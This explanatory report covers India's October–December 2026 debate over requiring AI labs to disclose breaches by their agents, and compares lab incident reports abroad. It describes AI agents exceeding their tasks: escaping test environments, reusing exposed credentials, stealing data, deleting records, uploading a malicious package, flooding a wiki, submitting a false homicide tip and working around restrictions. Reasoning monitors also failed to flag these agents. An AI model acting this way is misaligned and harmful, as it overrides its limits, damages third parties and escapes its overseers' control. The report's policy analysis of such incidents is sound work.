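# India's debate over making AI labs disclose agent breaches, October to December 2026

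## What did CERT-In report in October 2026?

On 15 October 2026 the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), India's national agency for cyber incidents, reported that AI agents under test had entered the live computer systems of Indian organisations and read confidential records. The agents came from more than one AI lab, meaning an organisation that develops and tests advanced AI models. None of the Indian organisations had noticed the intrusions. CERT-In learned of them from the labs through what it called voluntary disclosures, which are reports that a lab makes without being legally required to.

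The news set off a debate over whether India should keep relying on that choice or adopt a formal disclosure rule, which would require labs to report specified incidents to an authority, to those affected, or to both. The government was already preparing a consultation paper on AI regulation, which the IT minister had promised a week earlier. Almost everything the public knows about the Indian incidents comes from the advisory that CERT-In published that night.

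### AI agents, and why labs let them online

An AI agent is a software system built on an AI model that plans work, uses tools and acts on computers or the internet with little human direction. CERT-In defines the term in nearly the same way and adds that an agent can do this "over extended periods". A chatbot, by contrast, waits for a question and answers it. *When AI agents go rogue* (Seth, 2026) explains that an agent can search the internet, open files, operate software and work through a series of tasks, and that it needs only access, not a physical body, to become a cyber threat.

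Labs evaluate their agents before and after release. The developer or an outside tester runs these evaluations to test what a model can do or how it behaves. Some evaluations need the real internet. For example, a lab testing whether its agent can find a figure on a government website has to let the agent visit real government websites, because a mock-up will not contain all the dead links, login pages and missing files that the agent will meet in ordinary use. A lab would normally test hacking skill in a closed environment, and an agent that touches an outside company's systems during such a test has escaped that environment.

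Both sorts of test went wrong elsewhere in 2026. In June an OpenAI agent was given the harmless task of finding public information about spending on medicines in Australia. It couldn't find what it needed on the Medicare statistics portal and, by Seth's account, went on to obtain files that were not public. Kanchwala reports in *AI Agents Have Accessed Indian Firms’ Systems & Sensitive Data Without Permission* that OpenAI disclosed the other case in July. During an internal test of hacking ability with reduced safeguards, two of its models escaped their test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. CERT-In places the Indian incidents within "research and evaluation activity on the internet". That wording fits the Australian case, in which the agent was already working online, better than it fits an escape. But the agency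 did not publish the tasks, so the resemblance is only a guess.

### CERT-In and its ministry

CERT-In sits under the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY, also called the IT ministry) and responds to cyber attacks on Indian networks, according to Hindustan Times' *The two kinds of AI attacker CERT-In flagged* (2026). It also runs training and drills, monitors threats and attack campaigns from a command centre, provides forensic support for police investigations, and advises organisations on planning for a cyber crisis, according to a January 2026 document from the government's Press Information Bureau (PIB). MeitY makes policy and is responsible for the consultation paper on AI regulation. CERT-In, which received the labs' reports, therefore answers to the ministry that would have a large role in any rule making such reports mandatory.

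CERT-In's October document is an advisory, meaning a warning with recommendations. It does not have the statutory force of the Directions that CERT-In issued under the Information Technology Act in April 2022, which bind the bodies they cover. A legal commentary on Mondaq drew the same distinction for an earlier CERT-In advisory, from April 2026. The October advisory's "critical" severity rating reflects how dangerous CERT-In thinks the threat is and does not make the recommendations mandatory.

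### One advisory, two kinds of incident

CERT-In released the advisory, *AI Agents as Attack Vectors* (CIAD-2026-0049), late on a Thursday evening. Reuters called it India's first official account of this kind in *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms' live systems, government says* (2026), published in The Straits Times. A month later, Goswamy (2026) also described it as India's first disclosure of a cyber incident carried out by an AI agent, in *What AI Agent Attacks Mean for India's Cyberspace*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank. "First" here means the first to become public. Without dates for the intrusions, nobody outside CERT-In and the labs can say when they began.

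CERT-In opens by grouping together incidents "in which the attacker was an AI agent". The phrase covers two very different situations. In one, a lab's own agent went beyond its task during research or evaluation and entered an Indian organisation's systems. In the other, criminals deliberately used freely available agent software against Indian targets.

The debate over disclosure concerns the labs' agents. A lab can find out from its own records what its agent did, and a law can require it to report this. Criminals who misuse open tools will not report themselves, so a disclosure rule for labs would leave CERT-In just as dependent on its own investigations to find them.

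The opening lines are also unclear about how the incidents were discovered. CERT-In jointly credits the labs' voluntary disclosures, its own forensic analysis of suspicious activity, and its own threat hunting (searching networks for intruders that no alarm has reported). Some press coverage did the same. Bot Mutiny's *CERT-In Says AI Agents Read Personal Data at Indian Organizations During Testing* (2026), a summary of reports in TechCrunch and The Hindu, repeats The Hindu's account that the agency's hunting and the labs' reports together led to the disclosure. Further down, the advisory credits the labs with every incident involving agents under evaluation and lists only the criminal campaign under CERT-In's own threat hunting, which suggests that CERT-In did not find the labs' agents either.

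### What the labs' agents did

CERT-In reported that it had received "multiple voluntary disclosures from AI model providers", or AI labs. The labs said their models had reached Indian organisations' live systems (those in daily use, not test copies) and had gone beyond what their assigned tasks authorised.

The word "authorisation" covers two permissions. A lab sets the bounds of its agent's task, and the owner of a computer system decides who may enter it. An agent could follow its instructions and still trespass if the person who wrote them was careless. According to CERT-In, the agents in the Indian cases went beyond their task and gained unauthorised access. The agency does not explain how far beyond the task they went, or whether their instructions had forbidden such a step or the people who wrote them had failed to foresee it. Those details affect how much blame a lab deserves, but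 matter less to whether it should report the breach.

Once inside, the agents read business records, including personal data and confidential material. CERT-In mentions only reading and, as TechCrunch noted in the coverage that Bot Mutiny summarises, did not say whether the agents had altered any systems. TechCrunch also judged the Indian cases worse than the Australian one on access to personal data, because agents read such data in India, while OpenAI had found "no evidence" that its agents touched individuals' medical or criminal records in Australia. The comparison is fair but limited, because CERT-In did not say whether the personal data was as minor as a customer's name on an invoice or as sensitive as a patient's diagnosis.

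The agents got in using exposed credentials and connection settings. A credential is a password or digital key that proves a user or program is allowed into a system. Connection settings tell a program where a database or service is and how to reach it. Developers sometimes leave these details in an application's configuration files or in published code. The other route was overly broad permissions on cloud services, which can let an account meant for one narrow job reach much more.

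Whether this counts as hacking depends partly on how the word is used. The Reuters headline described the agents as breaking in. According to Bot Mutiny, TechCrunch contrasted the incident with the Hugging Face case, in which OpenAI's agents found and exploited software flaws; in India, the agents appeared to have used access that had been left exposed. CERT-In's own term, unauthorised access, applies whether or not the agents exploited a flaw.

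The use of valid keys largely explains why nobody noticed. In Business Standard's *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* (2026), Rajesh Chhabra of the cybersecurity firm Acronis said that exposed credentials or unnecessary permissions give easy access to information without setting off security alarms. Anyone using a valid key looks like a legitimate user to the system. The article says that "most" of the companies were unaware of the breach, but the advisory says that none of the affected organisations detected the access and that in every case the lab disclosed the incident after its own internal review.

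That last clause is probably the most consequential in the document, because CERT-In could count an incident only if a lab had kept records of what its agent did, looked through them, recognised that the agent had strayed into an Indian organisation's systems, and decided to tell the Indian authorities. The cases that CERT-In knows about are therefore a minimum, and the agency mentions no independent means of estimating how many others there were. Its information about the known cases also comes from the labs whose agents caused them. That is no reason to think the accounts false, since a lab gains little by inventing a breach, but it does mean that the labs chose what to look for.

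CERT-In also observed that agents re-derived and reused the same exposed credential in separate operations. Stopping one run therefore doesn't fix the problem, because an agent in a later operation could find the same key again. A lab can restrain its own agents, but only the key's owner can cancel it, and an owner who doesn't know about the intrusion has no particular reason to do so. Until the owner cancels the key, any other lab's agent or any criminal who finds it can use it, so telling the victim helps fix the problem as well as being a courtesy.

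### The criminal campaign

CERT-In reported that attackers running a financially motivated campaign against Indian entities had abused publicly available toolkits built around AI agents for probing and breaking into computer systems. Security professionals use this type of software to test defences. Others had misused and renamed the toolkits, and CERT-In observed many deployments on infrastructure in several countries.

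Agent tools cut the time between an attacker's first entry and the final damage from days to a few hours. Several agents worked in parallel for hours or days at a stretch. Organisations that only partly cleaned up after an attack suffered a larger one within days.

The drop from days to hours, the parallel operations and the repeat attacks were all features of the criminal campaign, not of the labs' agents. CERT-In does not report that the agents under evaluation did damage, demanded money or returned after a clean-up. Victims who were unaware of the first intrusion would not have cleaned up after it.

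CERT-In found that the root weaknesses in all the recent incidents involving AI agents were conventional ones that security teams have known about for years. The list in The New Indian Express' *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert* (2026), a report from the news agency PTI, starts with credentials and keys exposed in source code, in the histories of public code repositories and in configuration files. The new element was the way AI searched for such weaknesses. It found and exploited them "faster, more exhaustively and at greater scale than human attackers", according to a passage that The Hindu quoted and Bot Mutiny reproduces. CERT-In supports the claim about speed with figures from the criminal campaign. For the labs' agents, it cites the repeated rediscovery of the same credential, which is better evidence of thoroughness than of speed.

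This supports both sides of the argument over who should carry the burden. If ordinary lapses let the agents in, Indian organisations could have kept them out by ordinary means, and a lab may point to that. But a lapse that was tolerable when a human intruder had to stumble on it becomes much more dangerous once the labs set software running that can search public code continuously.

### What CERT-In left out

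CERT-In named neither the labs nor the affected organisations. Kanchwala notes that the agency has not linked the Indian cases to the Hugging Face incident or to any named company, so the frequent mentions of OpenAI in press coverage of the advisory are context and do not identify it as one of the labs. The agency gave no count of incidents, no dates and no measure of how much data the agents read. The plurals in the text imply only that there were at least two disclosures, two labs and two organisations.

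*オーストラリアに続きインドでも、AIエージェントによる不正アクセスが発覚* (Deshmukh, 2026), a Japanese-language post by a translator in Pune, draws on The Hindu's coverage and gives a fuller list of what CERT-In left out. CERT-In did not identify the organisations' sectors, say where the intrusions came from, or make clear whether anyone had told the victims afterwards.

An agency in CERT-In's position may have good reasons not to name victims or labs. A published list of victims would point attackers towards organisations whose keys might still be exposed. A lab that came forward voluntarily and was then named in a critical alert might be less willing to report again. CERT-In has not said that these were its reasons.

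The advisory gives no dates, so outsiders cannot work out how long the labs took to notice what their agents had done, or how long they then waited before telling anyone. It also gives no count of the incidents, which could be a handful or a great many. Indian companies cannot tell from it whether the agents read their records, and neither can the people whose personal data those records held. TechCrunch asked CERT-In for more information, according to Bot Mutiny, whose report of 17 October still listed the labs, the organisations and their number as unknown.

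### What CERT-In asked for

To address these weaknesses, Indian businesses are advised to scan code repositories and configuration files for exposed credentials, replace any compromised keys, remove applications they no longer use and limit cloud access to what each job needs, as Kanchwala reports from coverage by the technology site Digit. An organisation that confirms unauthorised access should treat its systems as compromised until a forensic check clears them. These measures are sensible, and most would help equally against human attackers and a lab's stray agent.

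In the advisory, CERT-In also asks those who build and study AI models to isolate their tests from systems in daily use and to limit what an agent can connect to. Deshmukh's post keeps the technical wording, "default-deny network egress", which means that an agent's environment blocks every outgoing connection except those the lab has approved in advance. This could have stopped the Indian intrusions, because an agent that found a key in public code could not have connected to the company's system to try it. It also makes some evaluations harder to run, because a lab that sets an agent an open-ended research task cannot list in advance every website the agent will need.

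Kanchwala also lists requests about identity and records: fake credentials for tests, a separate, short-lived identity for each agent run, tamper-resistant logs, and a block on reusing third parties' credentials. The block directly addresses what the agents did in India. Separate identities and reliable logs would let an investigator tie an action to a particular run. The labs' internal reviews uncovered all of these cases, so the quality of the labs' records limits what anyone else can learn.

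CERT-In also recommended that developers promptly notify affected organisations and CERT-In itself. The labs had just shown that they would sometimes come forward voluntarily, but the recommendation goes further than what they are known to have done, because it covers the victims as well as the agency. Kanchwala's account of the recommendation includes no deadline, severity threshold for reporting, or penalty, all of which a formal disclosure rule would need.

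## How well did voluntary disclosure by the labs work?

Outsiders lack the dates they would need to follow any of the Indian cases from beginning to end. Two American labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, have published accounts of comparable incidents elsewhere, several of which include dates. Victims and authorities learned of an incident only after the lab had found it in its own records, judged it worth reporting and chosen whom to tell. In the cases with full dates, all of them Anthropic's, the company took months to find an incident but reported it within days of finding it. In at least one case, OpenAI knew what its agents had done and did not tell the public.

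### Finding the incident

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests for anything similar. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and by 24 July had found three incidents in which its Claude models entered the live systems of real organisations. It sent notices to all three organisations on 27 July and published its report on 30 July.

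The first notice came quickly, four days after the search began, but the earliest incident dated from April, roughly three months before anyone looked. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions either.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden data. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environments, the models did have access, and neither company knew. Anthropic conceded that checking the connections beforehand, watching the tests in real time or reading the logs more thoroughly could have exposed the problem sooner. A light check would probably have missed it, because the three incidents involved only six runs, about one in 23,500. A random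 sample of a thousand runs would have had roughly a 4% chance of including any of them.

Anthropic's July search also missed a break-in from January 2026, which involved an early version of its model Claude Opus 4.6. The search had overlooked a set of transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model wrote and did. Staff found them in August, at least six months after the break-in, while assembling material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation that had agreed to investigate. Anthropic described this fourth incident in an assessment published on 9 September.

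Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged for signs of internet access. The company found no other case "of similar or worse severity", which does not rule out less serious cases. No government agency could have carried out this search from outside, because the lab holds the transcripts. Relying on the result also means placing a lot of trust in an automated reviewer. When Anthropic tested some of its newer monitors on the old incidents, those that read a model's written reasoning would have missed the most worrying one, because the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation and the monitors treated this as true. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably.

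Detecting breaches in real time is the obvious way to shorten the months they go unnoticed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that blocks an action and alerts a human when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape it or unexpectedly obtains internet access. This would help when a sealed test environment turns out to have internet access. It seems less suited to agents whose tasks put them on the open internet from the start, as CERT-In said happened in the Indian cases. Internet access is expected for such agents, so the monitor has to recognise a bad action on an ordinary website.

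In one case the public did not have to wait for the developer to disclose an incident, because an outside organisation had run the test and was willing to publish. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a report on its own hacking evaluation of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately switched on internet access, as was then its standard practice. Anthropic published its own assessment on 23 October, 80 days after AISI's report.

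### Deciding what to report

OpenAI already knew about its "wiki incident" when researchers made it public. On 4 September, researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had left about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received around 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers reconstructed deleted pages from the site's edit history. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

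OpenAI explained that it had regarded the wiki incident as misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intend, and as similar to examples it had already published (Engadget, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). It said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour, especially when it did not look like a traditional security incident, and promised a framework within weeks.

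The lack of a standard is a plausible explanation for the wiki incident. Agents that fill a nearly abandoned wiki with posts have not obviously committed a data breach, and a security team working from a list of breach types might not know how to classify the incident. The missing standard explains less well what happened when legislators asked directly. US Representative Pat Ryan said that he and a colleague, Greg Casar, had written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company had refused to answer, according to Fortune (2026). No US law obliged it to disclose the incidents. The European Commission, which does have a reporting law behind it, confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, though it would not say when. The public learned of the incident from outside researchers.

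OpenAI then disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in September, and by 16 October it had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June and so more than three months old, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The criticism over the wiki may have sped up publication, but OpenAI was also still investigating, so the order of events alone doesn't show why the cases came out when they did. In its September statement, quoted by Engadget, the company said it was continuing to notify parties whom its models had affected "in less significant ways". OpenAI itself was judging how significant the effects were, and some of those it considered less affected had not yet been notified.

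A lab also decides who counts as affected. In one of Anthropic's July incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran the package during the hour or so that it was available. Anthropic counted one affected organisation, a security company whose credentials the model stole and used to gain further access. That is a sensible way to count break-ins, but the owner of another machine that ran the package might have considered themselves affected too. Anthropic also told the PyPI team, whose security systems had already removed the package.

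Anthropic's October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), covers milder behaviour. It groups the cases into four kinds: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a browsing tool. The company withheld the names of the organisations involved and limited the detail about each case, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It notified every US government agency involved and briefed the White House.

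Those are good reasons for discretion, and a victim may have more to lose from publicity than the lab does. But discretion also means that outsiders have to take the lab's description largely on trust, and Anthropic's own reports show why a first description may be wrong. In July the company presented its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. By September, after further experiments, it had concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and had acted recklessly. In July Anthropic had also praised its newest model for stopping once it realised that a target was real. When researchers reran that test from various points in the transcript, the model kept attacking in most cases.

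The account of the damage also changed. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had taken credentials from one company and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. The September summary of the same incident adds that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

Anthropic blamed the overconfident July explanation on its wish to disclose quickly. A lab that waits for a full investigation leaves victims exposed in the meantime, so publishing early and correcting later was probably the better choice. The company also deserves credit for publishing a correction that made it look worse. But the correction depended on Anthropic's willingness to keep investigating itself.

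### How long the victims waited

The Australian government learned only in September of the June breach at Medicare, its public health insurance scheme, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Based on the months alone, the delay was between 63 and 121 days. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The Straits Times reported that OpenAI apologised.

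Those dates do not show when OpenAI learned of the breach, so the length of the delay alone cannot establish what went wrong. OpenAI may have been unaware of the breach for most of the summer, which would point to poor monitoring, or it may have known in June and waited until September, in which case the fault would lie in its decision about disclosure.

The dates for the Philadelphia case are much better. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5, a model it already sold to customers, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Late on 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved killing and filled in the form for tips from the public. It claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) cites Anthropic's account that the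 page contained no description.

Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), which cites the local television station 6abc. It notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, and published its report two days later. The police went 81 days without being told. Anthropic did not know about the tip for the first 72 days, then took another nine to notify them.

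| Incident | Agent acted | Lab found it | Affected party told | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three hacking tests | April onwards | 23–24 July | from 27 July | about 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| Anthropic, fourth hacking test | January | August | by 9 September | at least 6 months |
| Anthropic, Philadelphia police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 81 days |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | June | date not established | September | 63 to 121 days |

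The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". In a statement carried in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, the department also said that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and that companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. Anthropic was lucky that the tip did no known harm. The website's system had marked it as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to the police. If the filter had let it through, detectives could have spent weeks on a witness who did not exist.

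Anthropic said it had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny quotes its explanation that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". Anthropic described most of the behaviour in its October report as "persistence", in which a model that cannot finish a task works around a restriction when it should stop. That label doesn't fit the false tip very well, since no restriction was blocking the model. A gap in the instructions is a more convincing explanation, and it puts more of the responsibility on the people who wrote them.

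Anthropic considered all the October cases significantly less severe than its earlier break-ins in terms of alignment and security. That view is reasonable by that measure, since the model used a public form that was open to any visitor. The police judged the same act by the harm false testimony might do to their murder inquiry. After the incident, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

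### Did OpenAI or Anthropic report the Indian cases?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have said publicly that its agents entered Indian systems, or to have responded to the October advisory. The Reuters report in The Straits Times included no comment from either company. Two weeks after the advisory, *Black October Gets Worse* (Pereira, 2026) still described the agents and models involved as unidentified. Either company may have commented somewhere less visible, and a lack of comment is not an admission or a denial.

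The published incident reports do not establish whether one, both or neither of these two companies was among the labs that reported to CERT-In. Anthropic did not name the affected organisations, so readers cannot tell whether any of them was Indian. One of Anthropic's models read credentials from an exposed page during a hacking test, and CERT-In reported exposed credentials in India, but this similarity does not prove a link. Exposed credentials are among the most common ways into a badly secured system, and any lab's agent could have used them.

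### The case for and against relying on the labs

Supporters of voluntary disclosure can point to the Indian cases, which would have stayed unknown without the labs' reports. The organisations Anthropic reached in July and the Philadelphia police also learned of the incidents only because the lab told them. Outsiders discovered or reported incidents first where they had their own records to examine, such as the wiki's edit history or AISI's test runs. An intrusion into a private company's server leaves outsiders much less to examine, and even a victim who noticed it might be unable to connect it with a lab.

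OpenAI's publication of the Hugging Face case also prompted Anthropic to begin its July search, and Anthropic urged other labs to make similar reviews. It then published findings that embarrassed it, including one that its first search had missed. A company trying to conceal problems would be unlikely to do this. Labs might search less eagerly if everything they found brought a penalty, but these cases provide no evidence of this.

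However, the labs kept considerable discretion over what they disclosed. OpenAI knew about the wiki but did not disclose it until researchers had. According to Ryan, it also declined to tell legislators whether there were other cases. OpenAI and Anthropic both graded the severity of their own incidents, and in September, months after the incidents had begun, both were still working out their criteria for reporting. They can be criticised in detail because they published details, but the available record is not a fair sample, since it leaves out any intrusion that a lab found and kept quiet about. Judging the voluntary system by published cases therefore probably makes it look better than it is.

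The wiki is stronger evidence for a legal duty to report than the long delay in Philadelphia. Requiring Anthropic to notify the police as soon as it found the false tip would have saved nine days at most, and about three days in the July cases. Most of the delay came earlier, while the evidence sat unread in the company's logs, and only better monitoring, voluntary or required, would have shortened that part. A duty to report would have mattered far more where a lab already knew and said nothing, and those cases are the least likely to appear in a voluntary record.

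## Was India already moving towards binding AI rules before the advisory?

India had been moving towards binding AI rules for some months before CERT-In published its October advisory, but the plans reported by then did not require AI labs to report breaches by their own agents. In late 2025 the government held that existing law was enough. By July 2026 the senior civil servant at MeitY thought a new law might be necessary, and on 8 October, a week before the advisory, the minister promised a consultation paper. Officials mostly cited deepfakes and attackers who use AI as their reasons.

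### The Guidelines of November 2025

MeitY launched the India AI Governance Guidelines on 5 November 2025. Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, led the committee that wrote them, which the ministry had appointed in July. News On AIR's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) reported that the government's Principal Scientific Adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood, described the spirit of the framework at the launch as "Do No Harm".

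*India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) adapted seven principles from a central bank committee's report on AI in finance: trust, people first, innovation over restraint, fairness and equity, accountability, understandable by design, and safety, resilience and sustainability. "People first" meant that humans should, as far as possible, keep final control over AI systems, and that accountability requires human oversight. "Innovation over restraint" meant that, other things being equal, responsible innovation should take priority over caution.

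The committee saw no need for a separate AI law "at this stage". It preferred to have each sector's regulator oversee the applications of AI, rather than regulate the underlying technology. For example, a bank that used AI to approve loans would answer to the Reserve Bank of India. This works less well for a foreign lab testing an agent, because the lab may have no application in India and belong to no Indian sector. The committee left room for firmer rules later. It recommended targeted amendments to existing laws, expected that some voluntary measures might become mandatory as the industry matured, and put new laws in the long-term part of its action plan.

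The committee also anticipated some of the problems with agents. It listed loss of control as one of six categories of risk and said that highly autonomous agents might require India to rethink how it governs AI. It recommended human checks at critical decisions, regular testing, audit trails and, where a system acts too fast for a person to follow, automatic limits such as circuit breakers. These controls make sense for a power company that runs its own AI system, but the organisations in CERT-In's October advisory could not apply them to the agents that entered their systems, because the labs were running those agents. The committee addressed its guidance for industry to people developing or deploying AI systems "in India", which may not cover a lab running tests abroad.

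Ravindran's committee proposed a national database of AI incidents to find out what harm AI was doing in India. Sector regulators and other authorised bodies could keep local databases in a common format, which would feed into the national one. The committee also wanted to use CERT-In's existing reporting channels to help monitor weaknesses in AI systems. Organisations would report their own incidents in confidence and "without the threat of penalties".

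The labs' reports to CERT-In in 2026 came close to this model, although the labs had no dedicated database to report to. *India AI Governance Guidelines*, the government summary published by the Press Information Bureau in February 2026, still listed a working database as a medium-term step. Removing the threat of penalties gives a lab less reason to hide an incident it has found, but does little to make it search its logs for incidents.

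The committee gave two definitions of an incident, and the choice between them would matter for the Indian cases. The main text used the definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, which requires that an AI system lead, directly or indirectly, to a specific harm such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a human rights violation or damage to property. The glossary definition is broader and includes events that could cause harm or violate legal rights. An agent that read confidential records and changed nothing would fit the glossary definition fairly easily, but to count it under the OECD definition, someone would first have to argue that reading the records was itself a harm.

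### Who would run the system?

The committee proposed a small, permanent AI Governance Group, chaired by the Principal Scientific Adviser, to coordinate policy across ministries and regulators. A Technology and Policy Expert Committee would advise it. The AI Safety Institute would test AI systems, assess risks, draft standards and represent India in the international network of similar institutes.

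Official documents are inconsistent about whether the institute already existed. Ravindran and colleagues called it recently established. In a foreword, S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at MeitY, wrote that the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme, had set it up. Three months later the Press Information Bureau listed it among the institutions that the Guidelines recommended creating, but in the same document repeated the committee's request that it receive adequate resources. Most likely, the institute existed by November 2025 but still needed staff and money.

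Even a well-funded institute could not have enforced a disclosure rule under this plan. The committee gave it research and advisory functions and left enforcement to the sector regulators. The institute could examine a model that a lab handed over, but the Guidelines gave it no power to demand the model or a report on what it had done.

### No new law, with one exception

Krishnan again argued against new legislation on 16 December 2025. The Week's *Govt prefers existing laws over new regulations to govern AI* (2025) quoted him as saying that India was already "a country with many laws" and that the government would avoid new ones for AI unless "absolutely necessary".

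Three days later Jitin Prasada, the junior minister at MeitY, formally told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, that a new "horizontal" AI law, one covering every sector, was unnecessary at this stage under the Guidelines. He said this matched the government's overall approach, according to Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025). The Guidelines created no independent audits, appeals or oversight bodies, and relied on existing statutes such as the Information Technology Act and the Digital Personal Data Protection Act. The release's title is therefore a little misleading, because the Guidelines could discourage the unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI but only the existing statutes could forbid it.

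The government was more willing to bind companies when it could do so by amending rules under an existing Act. *AI laws and regulation in India*, a guide by the law firm CMS, describes the amendments that took effect on 20 February 2026 as India's first binding obligations specific to AI. They cover realistic AI-generated audio and video, including deepfakes, and apply only to intermediaries, services such as social media platforms that carry other people's content. Platforms must remove AI-generated content within three hours if a court or competent authority flags it.

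India therefore had a binding AI rule almost eight months before the October advisory, but the rule did not cover labs' agents entering computer systems. It shows that in December the government objected to a general AI statute, not to every new obligation on technology companies.

### CERT-In's warnings in April and May 2026

Concern grew in the spring that the most advanced AI models, often called frontier AI, could help hackers. On 26 April CERT-In issued a high-severity advisory, *Defending Against Frontier AI Driven Cyber Risks* (CIAD-2026-0020). CERT-In warned that such models could find software flaws, write code to exploit them and carry out multi-stage attacks with minimal human involvement, according to Zee Business' *CERT-In flags ‘high-severity’ AI cyber risks amid Claude Mythos concerns*. Indian media, including Zee Business and Lokmat Times (*CERT-In warns of rising AI-driven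 cyber threats amid ‘Mythos’ concerns*, 2026), linked the warning to Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

CERT-In directed its April advice at potential victims: organisations, small businesses and individual users. Mondaq's *Frontier AI Risk Defence*, a commentary by the law firm Khaitan & Co, explains that organisations were to prepare for several attacks at once, monitor their systems in real time and train legal and management staff alongside the technical team. Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman also met bank leaders that month to discuss the risks, and the securities regulator formed a task force on AI-related threats.

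The same commentary argued that the gap between CERT-In's advice and a legal obligation was narrowing. CERT-In had previously required some organisations to show that they were following relevant advisories, and draft amendments to the rules for intermediaries provided for compliance with such documents. Khaitan & Co sells compliance advice, so it has some interest in clients taking advisories seriously, but its argument is plausible for an Indian company that CERT-In can question after an attack. It is less persuasive for a lab abroad, which would probably feel much less pressure to comply.

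On 25 May, CERT-In followed the advisory with a 38-page guide, *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026). It advised organisations to assume that intruders would get in, give each account only the access it needs and keep checking for exposed systems. In a separate note, Khaitan & Co highlighted the Blueprint's recommended deadlines for patching or otherwise mitigating software flaws: 12 hours for a flaw that attackers are already exploiting on an internet-facing system, a day for a critical flaw exposed to the outside, and five days for other high-severity flaws. CERT-In also recommended that organisations using agents limit what the agents may do, keep logs and have a way to shut them down in an emergency.

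The Blueprint was not binding either, though CERT-In used it to remind organisations of their existing duty to report certain cyber incidents within six hours of noticing them. Lawyers at Khaitan & Co suggested that an AI-enabled incident might push the government to intervene in the near term.

Much of this advice would have helped against the intrusions that CERT-In reported in October, since the agents used exposed credentials and excessive permissions. But the Blueprint's chapter on threats covers people who use AI to attack others or who attack AI systems. Both documents were about defending against criminals, and a lab's own stray agent was a different problem, so it is not surprising that neither led to a proposal for a disclosure rule.

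### Officials begin to discuss a law

While CERT-In was advising potential victims, other officials were discussing the companies that make AI. *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reported on 29 April that a new AI Governance and Economic Group was expected to push for a unified legal framework. The group seems to be a version of the AI Governance Group that Ravindran's committee had proposed, with a larger economic role. It would direct funding to uses of AI in healthcare, agriculture and education, and plan retraining for workers whose jobs AI might replace. A Technology and Policy Expert Committee would advise the group, as Ravindran's committee had recommended.

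The framework would cover every company that operates in India or offers AI tools there, including developers of language models and chatbots. It would set boundaries for their products and provide regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out new technology under supervision. An unnamed official told Aryan that such companies "must be held accountable and comply with domestic laws".

This was the first reported plan that might have applied directly to the large foreign labs. However, the report described only what unnamed officials expected one government body to argue for, and it did not mention incident reporting. If the law applied only to companies operating or selling in India, as reported, it might not cover a lab with no customers there that sent an agent to an Indian server during a test.

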